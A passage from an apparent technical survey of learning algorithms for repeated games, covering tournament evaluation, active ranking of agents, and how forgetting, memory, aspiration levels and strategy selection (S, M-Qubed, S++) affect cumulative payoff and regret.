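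Luck can matter even over many games. When Bouzy and colleagues reran the same pairings on the same 1,000 games, players' average payoffs changed by a mean of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.12. In the 2010 general-sum tournament, the top three players' averages were within 0.15 of each other after only 231 games. After each game in that tournament, the last-placed player was eliminated if the gap between the two lowest totals exceeded a threshold. The threshold depended only on the number of games played, not on how much the scores varied, and checking it after every game gave players more chances to be eliminated by a run of bad luck.

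Average results can obscure occasional very poor ones. Zawadzki and colleagues recorded 440 results in which an algorithm had the largest possible regret because it chose the worst action in every scored round. Nearly half came from fictitious play, or algorithms built on it, playing against copies of themselves in games that reward the two players for choosing different actions. The two copies kept choosing the same action and switching at the same time. To detect differences that averages miss, Zawadzki and colleagues also compared whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves.

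### Active evaluation

A full round-robin gives obvious losers as many matches as close contenders. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of matches as part of the ranking problem. At each step, an algorithm selects a task and two agents, observes their scores and reports a new ranking. The researchers measure how quickly this ranking approaches the correct one.

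Their error measure combines two mistakes. For m agents, of which the organiser cares about the best k, it is

error = α × (share of the true top k missing from the reported top k) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs within the true top k in the wrong order),

where α = (m − k)/(m − 1). Suppose the true order of eight agents begins A, B, C, D and the reported one begins A, C, D, B. With k = 3, the reported top three omits B, so the first share is 1/3. B and C are in the wrong order, which is one of three pairs, so the second share and the total error are also 1/3.

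Lanctot and colleagues compared ranking methods on artificial data and on results from 57 Atari games, with eight agents in each case. Elo, the chess rating system, considers only which agent did better and fits ratings so that a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning. Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts ratings to reduce the number of comparisons the ranking gets wrong. The UCB method treats agents as bandit actions and tests promising ones more often. The table gives the average error over 10,000 steps for k = 3.

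| Method | Artificial data, similar tasks | Artificial data, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| UCB | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

Plain averaging, the method closest to cumulative return, was among the best on artificial data and the worst on Atari. But the Atari result depends on which ranking counts as correct. No true ranking was available, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagreed least with those from the individual games. This ranking ignores the size of score differences, which favours methods that also ignore it. If learner A earns 1 more than learner B in nine games and 10 less in a tenth, A is better in most games but B has the higher total.

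In a tournament scored by cumulative return, the correct ranking is by average payoff over the chosen games and opponents, so the Atari result is no reason to abandon it. Elo or Soft Condorcet Optimization would suit a designer who wants a learner that does better in most games, regardless of margin. Either way, the designer should compare two learners facing the same opponent in the same game, because comparing the two players within a match would be useless in common-payoff games, where every match is a tie.

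Active evaluation is most useful for saving matches. An organiser can treat each pairing of game and opponent as a task and use a method such as UCB to give more matches to the leading learners. This works well for finding the best few, but less well for ranking everyone. When all eight agents were ranked on the artificial data with similar tasks, UCB's average error was 0.007, compared with 0.002 for testing every agent equally, probably because UCB collects little data on weak agents. The organiser must still fix the games and opponents in advance, because changing their proportions during the tournament changes what the average measures.

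## Improving a bandit learner with forgetting, memory and choice among strategies

UCB and Exp3 keep one running estimate per action. If such a learner earns little against other learners, a designer can make it forget old payoffs, let it remember the last round, or have it choose among strategies instead of actions. These changes can raise cumulative return, but the learner usually loses a regret guarantee.

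### Forgetting old payoffs

UCB rates an action by its plain average payoff. The hundredth payoff moves this average by 1% of the difference between the two, and the ten-thousandth by only 0.01%. A constant-rate update always gives the newest payoff the same weight:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (payoff − old estimate).

In the earlier example where the opponent switches from Scissors to Paper, the plain average for Rock falls from 1 to zero once losses equal wins, which takes 20 losses after 20 wins and 50,000 after 50,000. With the constant rate, it takes 69 losses in both cases, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. The constant rate therefore reacts much faster than the plain average when an action has a long record, but more slowly when the record is short.

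Forgetting helps UCB drop an action that has become bad, but not rediscover one that has become good, because neither the constant-rate estimate nor the plain average changes while the action goes unused. With payoffs between −9 and 9 and the bonus that Bouzy and Métivier used, UCB tries an action that looks 5 points worse than the best only about once every 12,500 rounds halfway through a match of 100,000 rounds. If that action has since become the best, each trial moves its constant-rate estimate by 1% of the difference between the new payoff and the old estimate. A plain average over its roughly 40 earlier uses would move by more than 2%.

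Bouzy and Métivier entered UCB, Q-learning and follow-the-leader in a tournament of random general-sum games, each with and without forgetting at a constant rate of 0.01. All three did better with forgetting. UCB with forgetting came second to M-Qubed with an average payoff of 4.862, and plain UCB came fourth with 4.739. The tournament eliminated players as it went, so these averages cover different opponents, and the ranks are better evidence than the difference of 0.12. Plain Q-learning had a higher average than Q-learning with forgetting (4.755 against 4.481) but came eighth rather than fifth. Q-learning also had more to gain from forgetting, because its original learning rate shrank even for actions it had hardly tried.

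Other experiments give less support to forgetting. Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, reran a tournament of uninformed learners with a fast and a slow version of each and found no overall benefit from faster learning. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, found that gradually lowering M-Qubed's learning rate made little difference to its results. Forgetting may also make cooperation less stable, as with the alternating Q-learners in Conjeaud's simulations.

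A learner with a constant rate loses UCB1's guarantee of logarithmic regret against a fixed opponent. That guarantee depends on averages that keep getting more precise, but an estimate with a rate of 0.01 never becomes more precise than a plain average of 199 payoffs. If two actions pay too nearly the same for 199 observations to tell them apart, the learner can keep choosing the worse one in a fixed share of rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

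### Remembering the last round

Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous action, so L earns 1 after H but only 0.3 after L. A learner that keeps one average per action lumps these two cases together. An occasional L earns 1 when the learner mostly plays H, and an occasional H earns 0 when it mostly plays L, so L looks better either way. The learner therefore tends to end up with 0.3 per round instead of the 0.6 it could earn by cooperating.

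A learner with memory keeps separate estimates for each state, which is the pair of actions played in the previous round. The prisoner's dilemma has four states and two actions, so the learner keeps eight estimates. If these estimates cover only the immediate payoff, the learner still plays L in every state, because after H it can earn 0.6 with H or 1 with L, and after L it can earn 0 with H or 0.3 with L.

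The learner must also account for what its action leads to. Q-learning does this by moving its estimate towards the payoff plus a discount factor times the value of the best action in the next state. With a discount factor of 0.95, playing H forever against tit-for-tat is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.95) = 12 once cooperation has started. The correct estimates are then as follows.

| Learner's previous action | Value of H | Value of L |
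|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 + 0.95 × 12 = 12 | 1 + 0.95 × 11.4 = 11.83 |
| L | 0 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 | 0.3 + 0.95 × 11.4 = 11.13 |

H is now better in both states, but after H its advantage is only 0.17, so small errors in the estimates can reverse the choice there. With a discount factor below 2/3, L would be better after H.

Q-learning's behaviour also depends on its initial estimates. If they are all zero and the players are at (L,L), the first trial of H earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimated value is also 0. Q-learning then returns to L. If every estimate starts at 20, the highest possible value when payoffs are at most 1, the learner keeps trying each action until experience has lowered that action's estimate.

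Bouzy and Métivier tested memory by letting the three learners with forgetting remember the last pair of actions. Matches lasted a million rounds. With both forgetting and memory, Q-learning won with an average of 4.194, UCB came third with 3.868 and follow-the-leader came fourth. M-Qubed came second with 4.053. The versions without memory came sixth, eighth and ninth. Memory helped all three algorithms, but the order of the top players is uncertain because the tournament ended after 18 games.

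They also ran the best learners against copies of themselves in four well-known games, for 100,000 rounds and ten runs each. UCB, Q-learning and follow-the-leader had both changes. In the penalty game, two pairs of actions give both players 10, but if the players aim for different pairs, each loses 100. The climbing game also punishes one-sided attempts to reach the best outcome.

| Game | Best possible average | M-Qubed | S | UCB | Q-learning | Follow-the-leader |
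|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Climbing | 11 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| Coordination | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Q-learning, which had won the tournament, did not reach the best outcome in any of the four games. UCB cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is weak evidence that memory helps, because two plain UCB learners can do the same. Bouzy and Métivier do not specify whether their UCB with memory counts future payoffs. If it does not, it would play L against tit-for-tat.

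An uninformed learner cannot observe the last pair of actions, but it can often infer them from its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the four outcomes give a player four different payoffs (0.6, 0, 1 and 0.3). Crandall and colleagues used this idea in R-lopars, a relative of Q-learning that remembers its own last action and payoff and starts with high estimates. They compared it with ten other uninformed learners in 12 games, with 300,000 rounds per match and 50 trials.

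| Learner | What it remembers | Initial estimates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-lopars | Own last action and payoff | High | 0.633 |
| Q-learning | Own last action | High | 0.597 |
| Q-learning | Own last two actions | Random | 0.590 |
| Q-learning | Own last action | Random | 0.583 |
| Q-learning | Nothing | Random | 0.546 |
| Exp3 | Nothing | Not applicable | 0.540 |

The two versions of Q-learning that remember one action differ only in their initial estimates, so the 0.014 gain of one over the other comes from starting with high estimates. Memory made a larger difference, but the version without memory also ignored future payoffs, which may explain part of that difference. In 600 random games, R-lopars again came first in every class. Its lead over Exp3 was 0.075 in games of conflicting interest but only 0.024 in constant-sum games, which are equivalent to zero-sum games. If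 payoffs were noisy, a designer would have to group similar payoffs together, because otherwise nearly every round would create a new state.

The 2026 Stag Hunt experiment of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, also supports combining memory with a measure that lets the opponent react.

A longer memory slows learning because the learner has more to estimate. With m actions per player and a memory of h rounds, it needs m^(2h+1) estimates. With three actions, a second round of memory raises this number from 27 to 243. But one round may be too little. Crandall and Goodrich tested a game in which only one player at a time can earn anything, so the fair solution is to take turns. Against a copy of itself, M-Qubed did not reliably learn to take turns with a memory of one round, but it did with a longer memory.

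Memory alone need not remove the no-regret guarantee, because a designer could run a separate copy of Exp3 in each state. In a game with nine states, this would raise the regret bound by a factor of about three. Counting future payoffs does remove the guarantee, because it can lead the learner to keep cooperating with tit-for-tat, which a no-regret learner cannot do.

### Aspiration levels: S and M-Qubed

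S keeps its current action while the payoff is at least its aspiration level and otherwise switches to another at random, without estimating the value of each action. The aspiration level starts high and moves a small step towards each payoff received.

Suppose two copies of S play the prisoner's dilemma, both starting from H with an aspiration of 1 and a step of 1%. Each player gets 0.6 from (H,H) and 0.3 from (L,L). Both payoffs are below the aspiration, so the players keep switching together between H and L. Their payoffs average 0.45, and their aspirations fall to 0.6 after about 130 rounds. From then on, only (H,H) meets their aspirations, so they settle on it. Against an opponent who always plays L, S alternates between payoffs of 0 and 0.3 until its aspiration falls to 0.3, after about 170 rounds, and then stays with L.

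In an earlier paper, Crandall and Goodrich argue that with suitable parameters, copies of S probably come close to a Pareto-efficient outcome in most non-zero-sum games. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no player could earn more without another earning less. S needs only its own payoffs as input.

But S is not a no-regret learner, and it can perform poorly against random opponents. If the opponent chooses H in half the rounds, L averages 0.65 and H averages 0.3. With an aspiration between 0.3 and 0.6, S abandons L whenever the opponent plays L, and abandons H just as often, so it uses each action half the time. It averages 0.475, which keeps its aspiration in the same range. Its regret is about 0.175 per round, however long the match lasts. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) reports the same failure for a version of S that chooses among strategies. UCB1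 and Exp3 eventually learned the best response to this opponent.

Crandall's *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* points out that an efficient response is often not secure. M-Qubed tries to be both efficient and secure by also using its own payoff table and the opponent's actions. Like Q-learning with memory, it keeps an estimate for each action in each state, and these estimates start high. It normally plays the action with the highest estimate, but switches to its maximin strategy if that guarantees more.

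M-Qubed also tracks its loss, which is how far its total payoff has fallen below what the maximin strategy guarantees. The designer sets a limit on this loss, and M-Qubed switches to a more cautious rule with probability (loss/limit)¹⁰. This probability is 0.1% when the loss is half the limit and 35% when it is 90% of the limit. If the loss reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy for the rest of the match.

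This rule ensures that M-Qubed's average payoff eventually reaches at least its maximin value, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, its expected Nash-value regret stays below a constant. Against an opponent that knew its current strategy in Rock-Paper-Scissors, M-Qubed at first lost nearly every round, and its average payoff took about 3,500 rounds to reach the value of the game. The rule can also prevent M-Qubed from exploiting a weak opponent, because a run of bad luck while exploring can lock it into the maximin strategy.

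Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed against 16 other learners in 12 games, with 300,000 rounds per match. It had the highest overall average, 0.616, compared with 0.600 for the runner-up. It did poorly in games with two equilibria that favour different players, coming tenth in one and eleventh in another, because opponents who insisted on their preferred equilibrium got it. When Crandall and Goodrich removed one feature at a time and ran M-Qubed against itself, only removing the high initial estimates clearly reduced cooperation.

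M-Qubed also came first in Crandall and Goodrich's random games with two to five actions, whereas Bouzy and Métivier found that it ranked low with five or more. The learning rate may explain part of this difference, since Crandall and Goodrich adjust it to the number of estimates, while Bouzy and Métivier fixed it at 0.1.

### Choosing among algorithms

No single learner did best against every opponent in these tournaments, so a designer may want to combine several. Bouzy and colleagues built two-layer learners. In each round, a top algorithm chooses one of the algorithms below it, and that algorithm chooses the action. Only these two algorithms then update their estimates.

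Bouzy and colleagues tried six algorithms in the top position, including UCB and Q-learning, and only S worked well. In a tournament with 100,000 rounds per match, S choosing between plain UCB and M-Qubed averaged 5.03. UCB with forgetting and memory came second with 4.67, and M-Qubed alone came third with 4.57. They had picked the winning combination after trying many others in similar tournaments, so the result probably overstates its advantage against new opponents.

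Another of their experiments shows how one opponent can produce such an advantage. When S chose among UCB, S and the greedy player described earlier, its average payoffs, summed over four opponents and two roles, were about 2 points higher than UCB's. But it gained about 3 points on UCB in matches against the greedy player, and without those matches UCB would have led by roughly 31.2 to 30.0. The tournament in which S chose between UCB and M-Qubed had no greedy player, so its result does not depend on this effect.

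Adding a third layer helped slightly. S choosing between the winning combination and M-Qubed averaged 5.04, compared with 4.96 for the original combination. A fourth layer did not help, even in matches of a million rounds. None of these combinations has a regret guarantee, and Bouzy and colleagues left open the question of why S works so well as the top layer.

### S++ and choice among strategies

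S++, which Crandall introduced in 2014, chooses among strategies that it computes from both players' payoff tables. Some propose a way of sharing the payoffs and punish an opponent who departs from it, while others follow the opponent's proposal. It also computes the maximin strategy and a strategy that learns a best response. For the prisoner's dilemma, S++ computes 12 strategies.

S++ then proceeds in four steps.

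1. Calculate each strategy's potential, which is the payoff it could reasonably achieve.
2. Keep only the strategies whose potential is at least the current aspiration.
3. Use S to choose one of them, and follow it for several rounds.
4. Move the aspiration towards the average payoff from those rounds, and repeat.

In Crandall's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual H gives each player 0.6 and mutual L gives each 0.2. Suppose S++ starts with an aspiration of 0.8, the average payoff from alternating between H and L against an opponent who always plays H. If the opponent refuses and the players earn 0.2 per round, the aspiration falls to 0.6 after about 41 rounds, and S++ can then choose strategies that aim for mutual H. S++ therefore tries for the higher payoff first, without spending time on strategies that could achieve little.

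Crandall tested this filter with four methods of choosing a strategy (S, UCB1, Exp3 and an epsilon-greedy rule) against 12 opponents in ten games. The measure was disappointment, a form of policy regret that compares the learner with the best strategy in its set. Without the filter, Exp3 did worst of the four against every opponent over the first 1,000 rounds, despite its regret guarantee. With the filter, average disappointment after 1,000 rounds was below 0.05 for all four methods. After 50,000 rounds, all four still earned more with the filter than without it. Crandall suggests that frequent switching between strategies makes a learner hard for its opponents to understand, and the filter reduces that switching.

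Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared S++ with 24 other algorithms across the 144 types of two-by-two game, which differ in how the players rank the outcomes. The table gives ranks by average payoff for three match lengths. The last column averages each algorithm's ranks over these lengths and six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and success in simulated populations.

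| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.4 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |

M-Qubed and Q-learning needed long matches to do well, which is consistent with the number of estimates they must learn. S and Exp3 also chose among whole strategies here. When S++ and Exp3 both chose from a simpler set, their mean ranks were 6.1 and 20.9, so the way S++ chooses mattered more than the richer set of strategies. The comparison did not include UCB.

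S++ was less successful with people. In four games, a person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. In a later study with three games, letting the players exchange messages before each round doubled the rate of cooperation. This happened both in pairs of people and when a person played with a version of S++ that could send and interpret messages.

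S++ has no external-regret guarantee, but it has a safety rule like M-Qubed's. Once its total payoff falls more than 100 below what its maximin strategy guarantees, it plays that strategy for the rest of the game. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this limits its long-run average shortfall to zero, but in a 1,000-round match it could still fall short by about 0.1 per round.

S++ must also be given the opponent's payoffs, which a bandit learner normally does not know. Crandall tested the effect of errors in this information by adding them to each player's beliefs about the other's payoffs in 50 random games with three actions. Even when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average payoff of S++ fell only slightly. Algorithms that committed to a single computed agreement lost much more, because they had fewer alternatives when that agreement was wrong.
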